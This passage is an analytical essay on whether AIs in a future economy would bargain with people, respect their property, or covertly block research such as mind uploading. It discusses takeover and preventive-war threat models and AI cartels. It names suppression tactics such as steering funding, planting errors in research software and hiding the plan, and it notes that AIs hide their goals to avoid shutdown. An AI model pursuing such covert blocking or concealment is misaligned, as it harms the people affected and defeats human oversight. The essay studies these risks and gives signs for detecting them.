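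Byrnes called such settlements extortion. He argued that after people paid off one AI, another could make the same threat five minutes later and demand far more. As people grew weaker, the best deal on offer might be a painless death for those who did not resist. Barnett accepted that extortion could happen but doubted it would leave people worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much new wealth. One per cent of an economy a thousand times larger would be ten times everything people have now. His answer holds if the demands stop at 99 per cent, but nothing in the bargaining model would make them stop there if people keep getting weaker.

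Goldstein limits the model to AIs of roughly human power. He says it doesn't apply to humans who step on anthills, because the stronger side loses less in a conflict as the gap in power widens. Barnett forecasts that the gap between AIs and humans will eventually become that wide, so the model supports him better in the early decades than in the later ones.

### Why both sides might fight anyway

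Fearon argues that wars happen because the sides disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep a deal. Barnett sees no good reason to expect either problem between people and AIs, but Goldstein argues that both are especially likely.

Bargaining can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. In the example with costs of 0.05 and 0.10, if the AIs put their chance of winning at 0.8 and people put it at 0.5, the AIs will demand at least 0.75 and people will concede at most 0.60, so no deal is possible. In general, bargaining fails when the AIs' estimate exceeds people's by more than the combined cost of a fight. The combined cost here is 0.15, so a deal can survive a fair amount of error. With costs of 0.0001 each, a gap of more than a fiftieth of a percentage point would prevent one. Low costs of fighting therefore leave people with a small share and also make it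 easier to lose even that by miscalculation.

Such errors seem likely. Goldstein notes that test scores for AI systems do not translate into chances of victory, and that there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from. Weapons that kill people may not damage software, and people might refuse to believe that a machine could beat them. An AI could demonstrate its strength to convince them, but a demonstration might do serious damage or reveal a method that works only once.

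The other difficulty is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that would suit both sides fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it once it is stronger. Suppose people and AIs redivide the world's wealth every decade. The AIs would win a fight this decade with probability 0.6, but from the next decade on with probability 0.99. If people fight now, they can expect a 0.30 share of the wealth in every decade, or 1.20 in total over four decades. If they keep the peace, they can get at most all of the wealth in the first decade and about 0.01 of it in each of the next three, or 1.03 in total. People therefore do better by fighting, even if the AIs offer to give up everything for the first decade.

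Yet both sides would do better with a permanent split of 65 to 35 than by fighting now. The split fails only because the AIs would have every reason to abandon it after ten years, and people know this. People therefore have a *preventive motive*, a reason to act against another party now because it would be stronger later. The AIs can work this out too, and may strike first. If people were instead the ones about to gain strength, for example by uploading, the AIs would have the preventive motive.

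Goldstein gives several reasons to expect the AIs' power to rise. More data and computing power make AI systems more capable, some abilities appear suddenly, and AIs can help to build better AIs. He adds that some bargains would shift the balance of power. Agreeing to let an AI improve itself, even a little, would make it stronger in the next negotiation, while an AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later one.

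Barnett expects gradual change, which supports his argument. Fearon later argued that rational parties can often renegotiate peacefully when power shifts smoothly, and Goldstein says sudden shifts are the dangerous ones. A rising power that already does well from trade also has less reason to overturn the arrangement. But smooth change avoids war by letting people concede a little at a time, and they could still end up very badly off.

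Goldstein also fears that a war would be hard to limit once it began. Human enemies often spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. He illustrates the problem with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets nothing. Each side therefore does best by fighting the kind of war it expects the other to fight. States coordinate on restraint by using obvious lines, such as a coast or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. An AI may have no civilians or territory of its own, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. His remedies include setting aside a territory for AIs, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect.

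### One AI or many

The argument depends heavily on the premise that AIs compete, which Yudkowsky and Soares question. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that a single AI might get far enough ahead to control the world, though they call this hard to predict. Even if several AIs of similar strength existed, they might merge or build a joint successor to pursue a mixture of their goals, leaving people to face a single owner that had no need for law.

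Assadi agrees that his case would fail against a single dominant AI. The main way an AI could become dominant is through an explosion in which software rapidly improves itself, and he puts the chance of that at 5 to 10 per cent. His estimate depends on how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress can accelerate itself if the number is above one but peters out if it is below. The evidence is noisy, and he thinks the two are about equally likely. He puts the odds of an explosion lower than even because it would happen too fast for anyone to build many new chips or collect much new data. He also expects AIs to enter the economy gradually because their skills are so uneven, though his evidence comes from models of late 2025, and newer ones may have filled some of the gaps.

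Slow progress would not by itself make AIs independent of one another. The agents that cooperated in the Hugging Face break-in were nearly all copies of one model. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book treats any number of copies working towards the same end as one AI. By that definition, an economy with a million AI workers could contain only three or four AIs, each with a good chance of reaching an agreement with the others.

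Yudkowsky and Soares expect such agreements to be easier for AIs than for people, because AIs may be able to inspect each other's minds or jointly build a third AI they all trust. Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party could hide a back door in the third AI. He is probably right that AIs will not coordinate perfectly, but they would not need to, since states that constantly cheat each other have still managed to partition a weak neighbour.

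In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025), an economist at the University of Mississippi, argues that even a single AI with no concern for people might not take everything. He imagines a superintelligence that needs zinc, which people own. It trades for the zinc as long as people can punish theft and are better off punishing it than letting it pass. He then removes people's defences from the scenario one at a time.

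- *People cannot punish the AI but can move to a rival.* The AI limits what it takes, because people who flee produce nothing for it.
- *People have nowhere to go.* A patient AI still takes only part of their output, as a sensible autocrat does, since ruined subjects would yield less next year.
- *The AI has no long-term stake in people.* They can threaten to produce only what they need to stay alive. An AI that wants more than this has to pay them in advance, because it cannot steal goods that do not exist yet.

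People do worse at each stage, but Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: no credible punishment, no escape and a short-sighted AI.

Thompson's model assumes throughout that people make something the AI wants. This is reasonable for a mine that people run, but much less so in an economy where machines do nearly all the work. Threatening to stop work would not deter an AI that can mine its own zinc. A rival AI would also have little reason to take in refugees who produced nothing. Thompson's second case also resembles a farm, where the owner looks after the animals only as long as they are profitable.

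### Whose property the law would protect

Assadi bases the argument on the value of secure property instead of the value of human work. Alaska's total wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and could win the war if Alaska resisted. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that the remaining states would wonder which of them was next, and people would stop investing. He points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized industry and took crops from peasants, and the economy collapsed. On this view property is a *focal point*, a rule that everyone follows because they expect everyone else to. AIs that took people's property would have to wonder which AIs would lose theirs next.

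Yudkowsky and Soares deny that AIs would draw this lesson. They argue that a farmer who takes eggs from his hens does not get a reputation as a thief, and that AIs could likewise take what people own while still honoring their agreements with each other. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and control over all the big decisions. Nobody could say when or how the humans there would take over, but they could be fairly sure that the mice would not stay in charge.

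Assadi answers that large differences in skill seldom lead to robbery within a shared legal system. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, and it does not rob him. However, the police and courts protect the seller, and Amazon does not control them, whereas unaligned AIs might.

The historical evidence is inconclusive, and some of it weakens Assadi's argument. He argues that removing the Cherokee from their land under President Jackson harmed even the Americans, because other tribes stopped trusting their offers and the wars got worse. That may be so, but American settlers did not conclude that their own titles were worthless. They bought and sold the land, and the economy grew. The harms Assadi describes also arose because other tribes could still fight. He accepts that total seizure may have benefited the settlers in Tasmania, who met a small, isolated people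 with no authorities they could negotiate with.

From these cases he concludes that people are in most danger if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs meets human society suddenly, and safer if many kinds of AI develop inside organisations that people also belong to. This seems right, and it partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because a norm against theft protects people only if AIs cannot easily exclude them from it. Humans are easier to tell apart from machines than Alaskans are from other Americans.

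AIs might also need law less than people do. The abstract for *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 University of Oxford lecture, traces the value of law to human weaknesses. People process limited information, favour their friends and struggle to coordinate in large numbers, and fixed rules help them cope. Agents without those weaknesses would have less reason to value such rules. They might still want secure property, but they could protect it through private arrangements that left people out.

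Byrnes also doubts that enforcement would work among AIs. He argues that most people follow norms without calculating and will punish a cheat even at a loss to themselves. Honest police and judges depend on this. He thinks powerful AIs would lack the instinct, so every guard in a society of AIs would also be a potential thief. Barnett thinks people learned to respect property and contracts because the rules worked, and that AIs in similar circumstances would learn the same. If he is right, AIs would respect human property for as long as doing so benefited them, which is less reassuring than respect from habit.

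### Pensioners and obsolete machines

Barnett's last premise is that AIs have a selfish reason to keep the rule. Young workers could outvote or overpower people over 90, but they don't confiscate their savings, partly because they expect to be old themselves. Today's AIs can expect newer models to surpass them, so they should want a norm that protects those who have been surpassed.

One critic replied that this would not deter any single AI, because its own theft would hardly affect the norm and it might as well steal before the others did. Barnett answered that ordinary laws deal with a lone thief, but taking the wealth of all humans would require a collective decision, much as a state would have to decide to seize the savings of everyone above a certain age. Those taking part would know that they were setting a precedent. This meets the objection, provided that no AI can take everything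 by itself.

A better objection is that the cycle may stop. AIs might learn to build successors that reliably share their goals, or to improve themselves without being replaced. Humans, or the first powerful AIs, would then be the last generation with reason to fear robbery. Barnett doubts that anyone will ever solve the problem so completely, and notes that even his own values have drifted. His critic still expected the losses to shrink quickly with each generation. An AI that expected to lose only 1 per cent of what it valued to its successors would have little reason to protect older generations, whether human or AI.

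The norm could also be narrower than Barnett hopes. Young people protect the old partly because they love their own parents and because the old can vote. AIs could agree to protect the property of retired AIs but not that of humans. Concern for their own property would deter them from this only if they believed the discrimination was likely to spread to them. Historically, some discrimination has spread to new groups, while some has stayed limited to the same group for centuries.

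### Legal rights for AIs

If AIs behave better when they have something to lose, people could give them legal rights. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes that the law let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as companies already can. Salib is a law professor, and Goldstein also worked on the paper on war.

They argue that without such rights, people and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Trade could change this, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and leaves it with 0, so attacking is always better. If regular trade adds 2 to each side's gain from peace, peace is worth 5, and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner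 for 4.

A side that expects an attack should still attack, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. Trade makes peace stable if both sides already expect peace, but it can't create that expectation. Salib and Goldstein therefore start with small, repeated deals, and they say that the rights they propose are not a complete solution.

Barnett supports the plan for a further reason. An AI that its owners can alter or shut down at will has a strong motive to hide its real goals. If it could pursue them openly, it would have less to hide. He would keep some controls on AIs as well, and he does not base the case on their welfare, although he thinks AIs may have a moral claim to rights too. (*AI welfare vs. AI rights*, from 2025, makes that claim more directly, arguing that protection without liberty would not be enough for them.)

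Byrnes compared this to ending burglary by giving burglars money. Whatever the laws are, an AI that wants something they forbid has a reason to cheat. Barnett replied that a good set of rules would leave most AIs with little to gain from breaking them, even if a few had goals that no rules could satisfy. His reply is persuasive as long as an AI can be caught, but Byrnes's comparison looks fairer once it can't.

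Assadi also argues that if AIs owned their wages, a company could recover the cost of training only from AIs that wanted to repay it, so the company would have to get better at alignment. He adds that AIs without any rights would have an obvious common cause against people, as the slaves of Haiti had against the French. He notes that Salib and Goldstein assume AIs will want to buy human labour, whereas his own version of the argument does not.

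The main risk is granting property rights too early. Property lets an AI buy computing power, lawyers and influence, so granting these rights is itself a bargain that shifts power. Some critics would withhold them until people have good evidence that an AI is aligned. One participant in the debate outlined a cautious middle course, in which people pay particular AIs without freeing them. A laboratory would place shares in a foundation legally bound to serve the AI's interests. The foundation would receive full title only if later, better checks found that the AI had not cheated. The AI would have to believe the offer, which is difficult when its owners control everything it sees.

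### Conditions for a lasting peace

The argument for trade holds only if AIs would lose a lot by seizing property, several AIs stay independent, and law outlasts human power. At first people can impose those losses themselves, because they run the power stations, the courts and the armies. Giving AIs rights would do the most good in this period, while people can still enforce their side of a contract. Later only other AIs could impose such losses, and they would do so only if they remained rivals and an attack on human property threatened their own.

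The form of people's wealth might then matter as much as the amount. If people and AIs own shares in the same companies, under the same rules and on the same register, AIs cannot easily cancel the human shares without raising doubts about all the others. If people instead live on a state payment made only to humans, AIs with enough influence over the state could end it in a single budget without making any AI's property less secure.

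## When blocking the research would be rational

An AI could respect people's property and still have a reason to keep them from becoming stronger. Life extension and uploading would strengthen people in very different ways, so an AI with such a reason would treat the two differently.

### What longer lives would change

A treatment for ageing would keep owners and voters alive, but it would not make them think faster, and it would add to their numbers only slowly. About 130 million people are born and 60 million die each year, in a world of a little over eight billion. If nobody died and births stayed the same, the population would grow by about 1.6 per cent a year and take more than forty years to double. It would take longer in jacob_cannell's scenario, where birth rates are falling.

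AIs would gain little from the deaths of property owners, because most people leave their property to other people. But deaths also change the electorate. A generation that grew up with AIs might be more willing to give them legal rights than one that remembers the world before them, and longer lives would slow the shift from one generation to the other. This is probably the best reason an AI could have to dislike life extension, but it is a weak one, because old people sometimes change their minds and an AI that doesn't age can wait.

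Some AIs would have a narrower motive. An AI running a company that has promised its customers a pension for life would lose money if they lived to 150. But it could charge new customers more or buy shares in the firm that sells the life-extension treatment, and either would be far cheaper than suppressing research worldwide.

### What uploads could do

Economist Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) describes an economy of uploads, starting from the fact that anyone with the hardware can copy software. In his example, a contract lawyer who has uploaded can borrow the price of a second computer brain, copy herself into it, and let the copy repay the loan out of its wages. The copy doesn't need to go through childhood or law school. Another copy pays for itself as long as its wages cover the hardware and whatever the lawyer considers a life worth living.

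A few uploads who think this way would be enough to push the pay of all contract lawyers down to nearly the lowest wage any of those uploads would accept. A large fraction of the profession might then be copies of one woman. Hanson later told Gizmodo that a single trained upload could become a billion good lawyers, in an economy that might double every month. At that rate, the economy would be about 4,000 times larger after a year.

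Uploads could also run fast. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's later book on the subject, describes uploads that think 1,000 times faster than people. Such an upload would live through nearly three years in a day. According to the review, Hanson expects the whole upload population to descend from a few hundred people, perhaps a thousand, chosen mostly for their productivity. Most of humanity could therefore be left out of the upload economy even if nobody blocked uploading.

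All this assumes that uploads arrive before AIs of human ability. Hanson states this assumption and warns that many of his conclusions may not hold once such AIs exist at a competitive price, as they already would in an AI economy. Running a lawyer's upload to draft a contract would mean simulating a whole brain, while an AI designed for the job could leave most of that out. If the AI needed a tenth of the computing power, it could charge a tenth of the price, so uploads would probably take very little paid work from AIs.

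Uploads might still compete for power. If every copy had a vote, one person with a million copies could outvote a city, and Hanson expects "one man, one vote" to need substantial changes. Uploads could also do research that biological people are too slow to do. Soares and Yudkowsky want humanity to stop building powerful AI and first make people smarter, perhaps by uploading them, so that they can work out how to build an AI that shares human goals. A hundred uploaded researchers running at 1,000 times human speed would do 100,000 years of work each year. If they succeeded, the unaligned AIs already running the economy would face a rival superintelligence that sided with people.

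### The preventive motive

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that one reason an AI would kill people is that they could build a rival superintelligence. He does not discuss uploading, but for an AI trying to prevent a rival, closing the laboratories that might produce one would be a more obvious first step than killing everyone.

In the last section's bargaining model, people had the preventive motive because AIs were growing stronger. Here AIs would have it. One case Goldstein cites is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to keep Iraq from ever having the bomb. He also draws on the political scientist Jack Levy, who argued that the motive is much weaker when the rising side is unlikely to overtake the other. By that standard, life extension gives AIs almost no reason to act. Uploading gives them one only if improved uploads could catch up with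 AIs that were improving too. Uploading would give people speed and easy copying, which AIs have had from the start.

People might offer a promise, for instance that uploads would never work on AI. Hanson's account suggests that such a promise would not last. Lenders would favour the uploads whose copies earned the most, so after enough rounds of copying, the promise would bind uploads who had not made it, most of them descended from the few with the most extreme values.

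An objection to Hanson published by Econlib (2016) is that fast uploads pass through many generations for each human one, so even a small risk of conflict in each generation adds up. Suppose uploads run at 1,000 times human speed, and each of their generations has a 0.1 per cent chance of starting a war with outsiders. In thirty calendar years, they would pass through 1,000 generations of thirty subjective years each, and the chance of at least one war would be 63 per cent. The critic feared for biological humans, who in Hanson's world own most of the wealth and do none of the work. AIs that owned most of the wealth could fear the same for themselves, although they would be able to keep up with the uploads.

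Hanson's reply to the fear of an upload revolt resembles Assadi's case for property. He writes that short people do not rise up and kill tall people, because blond people might be next and because short people have tall friends. Violence is more common between groups that live apart. He therefore advises people to let uploads work, borrow and lend in the same institutions as everyone else, and says in a footnote that the same applies to AIs capable of revolt. If he is right, AIs could make uploads less dangerous by letting them into the economy, and trying to keep them out might turn them into enemies.

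### A test with invented figures

Blocking pays if

*chance that it works × share of wealth saved > running cost and lost sales + chance of exposure × penalty*

Every amount is a fraction of the world's wealth. The sum includes lost sales because an AI that suppresses a treatment gives up what people would have paid for it. The penalty is whatever people and other AIs would take from the blockers after finding out.

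Suppose, using invented figures, that uploads would eventually cost AIs 2 per cent of the world's wealth, and that a secret campaign has an even chance of preventing this loss. The expected gain is 0.5 × 2% = 1%. The campaign and the lost sales cost 0.1 per cent, the chance of exposure is 30 per cent, and the penalty is 5 per cent. The total expected cost is 0.1% + 0.3 × 5% = 1.6%, which exceeds the gain, so blocking would be irrational. If AIs were so dominant that exposure would cost them only 0.1 per cent, the total would fall to 0.1% + 0.3 × 0.1% = 0.13%, and blocking would be rational.

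For life extension, suppose the wealth at stake is 0.01 per cent. The expected gain is 0.005 per cent, and blocking loses both times.

| Technology | Expected gain | Cost if people can punish AIs | Cost if they hardly can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading | 1% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| Life extension | 0.005% | 1.6% | 0.13% |

The result for life extension would hold even if the guesses were far off. The running cost and lost sales alone are twenty times the expected gain, so AIs would lose by blocking the research even if exposure were impossible. The penalty would probably also be higher than for uploading, because nearly everyone has lost somebody to old age, and people who learned that AIs had deliberately let those deaths happen would be reluctant to negotiate.

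The result for uploading is sensitive to the chance of exposure. Even with the 5 per cent penalty, blocking becomes rational once that chance falls below 18 per cent. AIs that advised every politician, as they do in jacob_cannell's scenario, might well get it that low. So AIs might rationally hold back uploading even in the early years of his boom, when people could still punish them. By the same reasoning, they have no motive to hold back life extension, but he predicts that both will be slow.

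The blockers may have less than an even chance of success. Hanson argues that without a world government, or strong agreements between governments, a ban would only move uploading to another country, and that people might upload in secret even under a world government. He also thinks delay would make the eventual change more abrupt, because computers would keep getting cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, a ten-year delay would let the first uploads run 32 times as many copies for the same money. But AIs that were improving quickly might need only a delay, since ten years could put them so far ahead that no upload would ever matter to them.

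### Rulers who feared railways

Blocking was the better choice in only one case, where AIs had become almost immune to punishment but still stood to lose 2 per cent of everything to uploads. A study of human rulers suggests that this combination may not last long.

In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) try to explain why some nineteenth-century governments opposed industry when they could have taxed it. They model a ruler who lives on taxes and so gains from any technology that makes his subjects richer. But new technology can also enrich his rivals or bring discontented workers together in cities, so the ruler weighs the extra revenue against the extra risk of losing his throne.

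In the model, the technology multiplies output by *α*. The ruler's security is *µ*, and *γ* measures how much more secure he is if he keeps the technology out. He stays in power with probability ½ + *µ* if he adopts it, and with probability ½ + *γµ* − (*α* − 1) if he blocks it. The last term is there because subjects have more reason to replace a ruler who keeps them poor. He blocks if

*α*(½ + *µ*) < ½ + *γµ* − (*α* − 1),

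with neither probability allowed to go above 1. Take a technology that raises output by 10 per cent (*α* = 1.1) and set *γ* at 3. These numbers are invented as well.

| Ruler's security (*µ*) | Stays in power if he adopts | Stays in power if he blocks | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.05) | 55% | 55% | 0.605 | 0.55 | Adopts |
| Middling (0.2) | 70% | 100% | 0.77 | 1.00 | Blocks |
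| High (0.5) | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopts |

A ruler blocks changes that would make his subjects richer only when he has some security but could still lose power. A very insecure ruler can't risk refusing such changes, and a completely secure one has nothing to fear from them.

Acemoglu and Robinson find this pattern in Europe. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused a plan for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and Austria built none until after his death in 1835. Russia built one railway line between 1825 and 1855. By 1860, industrial output per head was 64 in Britain, 11 in Austria-Hungary and 8 in Russia, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. British landowners invented little of the new industry, but they did not resist it because the House of Lords protected them, and they gave up power gradually over a century. The tsar's government changed course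 after it lost the Crimean War, and Japan's rulers did so after American warships arrived in 1853. In the model, too, a foreign threat makes blocking less attractive, because a backward country is easier to invade.

The authors call these readings speculative and say that they need proper statistical tests. Many theories can fit a few large countries, and Austria and Russia differed from Britain in many ways besides how secure their rulers were. The model's logic is more useful here than the history. AIs that nobody could challenge would be like the completely secure ruler. In the earlier test, dominance cut the penalty to 0.1 per cent but left the wealth at risk at 2 per cent. If dominance also cut the wealth at risk to less than 0.26 per cent, blocking would again be the worse choice. AIs would be most likely to interfere when people could no longer punish them but might still regain that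 ability with the help of uploads.

An AI might be more willing to block than the tsar was. He gave up the taxes that factories would have paid, but AIs that already did all the work would lose very little by going without uploads. In the model, as the gain in output shrinks towards nothing, every ruler blocks unless he is wholly secure or has no advantage to protect. People could not easily buy permission by promising AIs a yearly payment, because, as Acemoglu and Robinson point out, a ruler who has lost power cannot make anyone go on compensating him. AIs would face the same problem.

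But a deposed monarch could lose his land and sometimes his life, while an AI that lost its influence over governments might keep its property and customers. The tsar could also decide alone, because every minister owed him his job and no policy went ahead without his consent.

### A hundred firms and one secret

An AI economy might have no one in the tsar's position. Suppose that 100 AI firms own nearly everything, about 1 per cent each, and that one of them blocks uploading by itself. All the firms share the expected gain of 1 per cent, so the firm that acts gets only 0.01 per cent. It bears the whole cost, which is 0.13 per cent even when people can barely punish AIs. If people can punish the firm, it could lose everything it has, and its expected cost is about 0.4 per cent. Each firm would therefore want uploading blocked but prefer that another firm do it.

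The firms could form a cartel and share the cost. If the total were 0.13 per cent, thirteen firms would break even and fourteen would come out ahead. They would also have to keep the secret. If each of the fourteen had a 2 per cent chance a year of revealing it, the chance of exposure would be about one in four in the first year and 94 per cent over ten years, and Jacob_cannell's story runs for a few decades. A member could also leave the cartel and sell uploading to the customers the others were turning away.

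Goldstein describes how AIs might learn to act together in spite of such temptations. They could begin with strikes at companies that employ AI workers, then pool money for research that benefits AIs. Later they might run police forces to protect one another, collect taxes from other AIs and punish those that refused with cyberattacks. The taxes could also fund a campaign against uploading, and AIs that tried to leave the cartel could be punished. Goldstein presents these steps as a route to war, and people would be able to see most of them well before the last one.

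The calculation also changes if the hundred firms run on a few models whose copies work together, as copies did in the Hugging Face break-in. If four models ran all the firms, and each model's copies acted as one owner, each owner would receive a quarter of the gain, or 0.25 per cent. That is about twice the cost in the case where punishment is light, so any of the four would find it worthwhile to block uploading alone. With these figures, the same holds for up to seven equal owners. The number of independent decision-makers in an AI economy therefore matters more than the number of companies.

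### Drug companies that buy rival projects

Medicine provides good evidence that concentration makes suppression more likely. A company with a profitable drug sometimes buys a competitor's unfinished project and shuts it down. In the 2000s Questcor had a monopoly with Acthar, a hormone drug for infants with a rare and serious form of epilepsy. In 2013 it bought the US rights to a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, and did not develop it. The US Federal Trade Commission brought a case, and in 2017 Questcor's new owner settled for $100 million, which was small compared with the roughly $1 billion a year that Acthar was bringing in.

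*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) measured how common this is by following 16,015 drug projects from more than 4,000 companies. Other firms bought about 22 per cent of the projects, and in roughly a quarter of those purchases the buyer already had a drug or project for the same disease that worked by the same mechanism. After the purchase, these overlapping projects were 23.4 per cent less likely to show signs of development in any given year than projects whose buyers had no competing product (roughly a 13 per cent chance, against 17.5 per cent). Before the purchases, the two groups had developed at much the same pace. If buyers only wanted to develop what they bought, the overlapping projects should have done at least as well as the others, since their buyers knew the field.

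The researchers checked several innocent explanations. The drop was just as clear when the acquired company had only one project, so it can't be explained by buyers keeping each company's best project and dropping the rest. Only 22 per cent of the inventors went to work for the buyers, which suggests that most deals weren't made to hire the scientists. The drop appeared mainly where few other drugs competed and the buyer's own patent was far from expiring. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the price above which American law requires companies to notify the authorities. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3 and 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions, or 46 to 63 a year, were made to kill a project.

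A later study for the European Commission found something similar, but its evidence was less conclusive. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Commission study on Killer Acquisitions in Pharma*, the study started with 6,315 agreements between drug companies from 2014 to 2018 and found 240 in which the two sides had closely competing projects. In 183 of these, at least one project later stopped. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, reports that no public technical or safety reason explained the decision in 89 cases. The study concluded only that a wish to suppress competition could not be ruled out in those cases. Projects fail for many reasons that companies don't disclose.

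So companies do suppress medical research without any ill will towards patients, and they take some care to avoid attention. But the effect is modest. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that ending the practice would raise the rate at which drug companies develop projects by a little over 4 per cent. Nobody would notice a shortfall that small during an economic boom. To hold back a whole field, AIs would have to do far more than drug companies have done.

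Buying laboratories would probably not be enough. Questcor faced only one seller of one close substitute, whereas teams in many countries could work on uploading by different methods, and some would belong to governments or charities that would not sell. A buyer known to pay well for closing laboratories would also encourage people to open more of them. Cunningham and colleagues note that the prospect of a sale to a large company may likewise lead people to start drug projects they otherwise wouldn't, so the overall effect on society is unclear. AIs could still try methods available to few drug companies, such as giving bad advice to everyone who funds research or planting errors in the software that traces neurons.

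The finding about patents is less worrying. Companies whose patents were about to expire had little to protect and mostly left competitors alone. An AI model that expects a newer one to replace it within a year or two is in a similar position. It would have no reason to guard the wealth AIs will hold in thirty years unless it cared about its successors.

### Limits on copying instead of a ban

Acemoglu and Robinson also argue that a group strong enough to stop a technology is usually strong enough to tax it, so blocking usually makes sense only if the group fears losing power, not just income. Hanson similarly thinks that if voters insist that politicians do something about uploads, taxing uploads and their copies and giving the proceeds to those who lose out would be much better than prohibition, because total wealth would still grow faster than it would without uploads.

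AIs that feared the political power of uploads could ask for limits as well as taxes. The law might allow each person only one running copy, or give each original person one vote however many copies there were. It could also cap the computing power an upload may use. The AIs could seek all of this in public, so they would have no secret plan that someone could expose.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that such limits have an even chance of working, preserve three-quarters of what a successful block would, and lose 0.1 per cent to enforcement. The table shows the net result for AIs in three situations.

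| Situation | Wealth at risk from uploads | Penalty for secret blocking | Net result of blocking | Net result of limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can punish AIs | 2% | 5% | −0.60% | +0.65% |
| People hardly can, but uploads are still a threat | 2% | 0.1% | +0.87% | +0.65% |
| People hardly can, and uploads are a small threat | 0.2% | 0.1% | −0.03% | −0.025% |

Blocking is the best choice only in the middle row, and by a small margin. In the last row, AIs do best by ignoring uploads.

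Soares would object that limits need policing. He argues in a footnote that killing people sounds easier than building a surveillance system that clever humans would constantly try to get round. In a comment under the same post, Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter adds that several superintelligent guards for every human would not take many resources compared with feeding the human. If these estimates are even roughly right, a powerful AI would not need to kill people, or keep them from uploading, to protect itself from them. The estimates are less reassuring about weaker AIs, which might find people hard to monitor. Uploads could be harder still to monitor, because a copy can hide on any computer large enough to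 run it.

AIs might also not need to block the research, because people might do it themselves. Hanson expected voters and politicians to be horrified by "machine-people" who competed for their wages, and he thought they might ban uploading or restrict copying. A ban would count as blocking by AIs if they had secretly paid for the campaign or lied to voters about the risks, but not if people chose it freely, even if it suited the AIs.

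People who only want to go on living could accept a limit of one copy each. Hanson writes that someone who uploaded and refused to make copies could become effectively immortal and still grow richer. The limit would also prevent one person from becoming a million voters. It would do less to prevent uploads from designing a rival AI, since a few hundred fast ones might be enough. AIs worried about that would want to control how fast uploads ran and what they worked on, and an upload whose computer belonged to an AI firm would have trouble refusing.

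## Telling blocking from neglect and from slow science

People living through jacob_cannell's boom would notice that the old still died at about the same ages and that there were no uploads. They would not know why. At least four explanations would fit:

- AIs are blocking the research.
- Nobody with money wants it enough to pay for it.
- People themselves oppose it, or regulate it so tightly that little gets done.
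- The biology is hard, and the work is already going about as fast as it can.

A stall in life extension or mind uploading would hardly help anyone choose between blocking, neglect and slow science, because all three would produce one. Suppose an observer starts by giving blocking a 5 per cent chance and thinks a long stall is twice as likely with blocking as without it. Seeing one should raise his estimate to only about 9.5 per cent. To tell the explanations apart, he needs signs that differ between them.

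| Sign | AIs block it | Nobody pays | People oppose it | The biology is hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Money exists, but AI advisers steer it elsewhere or the laboratories keep closing | Little from the start | Investors are willing but wait for the law to change | Plentiful, with less and less to show for it |
| Refusals by AIs | Common, and no human rule explains them | Rare once someone pays | Common, and in line with published rules | Rare |
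| Failed replications | More in laboratories that depend on the suspect AIs | Few, because few people try | About as many as in other fields | Many, in every kind of laboratory |
| Trial approvals | Regulators turn down good applications on AI advice | Few applications, with ordinary success | Many applications and long delays, varying by country | Ordinary approvals, after which the treatments fail |
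| Chip design | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Veterinary medicine | Slow too, if the blocking is thorough | Ahead, if pet owners pay | Ahead, because the rules are lighter | Slow too |

Progress in chip design shows whether AIs are good at research but not what their motives are, since it would be fast in all four cases. If chip design had stalled too, the observer should suspect that the AIs were less capable than people thought.

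Veterinary medicine is much more useful, because dogs age by largely the same biology as people but die sooner. An American company, Loyal, is already testing a drug meant to lengthen life in about 1,300 older dogs. If dogs began living to 25 while their owners still died at 85, it would be hard to explain the lack of human progress by biology. If dogs didn't live longer either, the observer would learn less, because a thorough blocker would also have to hold back the dog drug to keep researchers from learning what to try in people.

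One could test for neglect by offering AI laboratories a large contract to work on ageing. If they accept and do the work well, the problem was a lack of customers. If they decline at any price, the next step is to find out which rule they are following. A human rule has an author and a date, and it usually applies only within one country, so research would move in some countries and stall in others. If AIs that operate everywhere were blocking the research, it would stall in much the same way in every country, but the same would happen if the biology were hard.

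To separate those two, he would need laboratories that do not depend on the suspect AIs. If a treatment keeps failing in AI-run laboratories but works in the others, hard biology is a poor explanation. If this pattern is ten times as likely with blocking as without it, his estimate of the probability of blocking would rise from 9.5 per cent to just over 50 per cent, which is still far from proof.

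He would also have to look for ageing research under other names, because companies often test drugs that act on ageing processes as treatments for a single disease. *Age-related diseases as a testbed for anti-aging therapeutics* lists drugs of this kind for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. If he counted only trials for ageing itself, he would miss these drugs and overestimate how much research had stalled.

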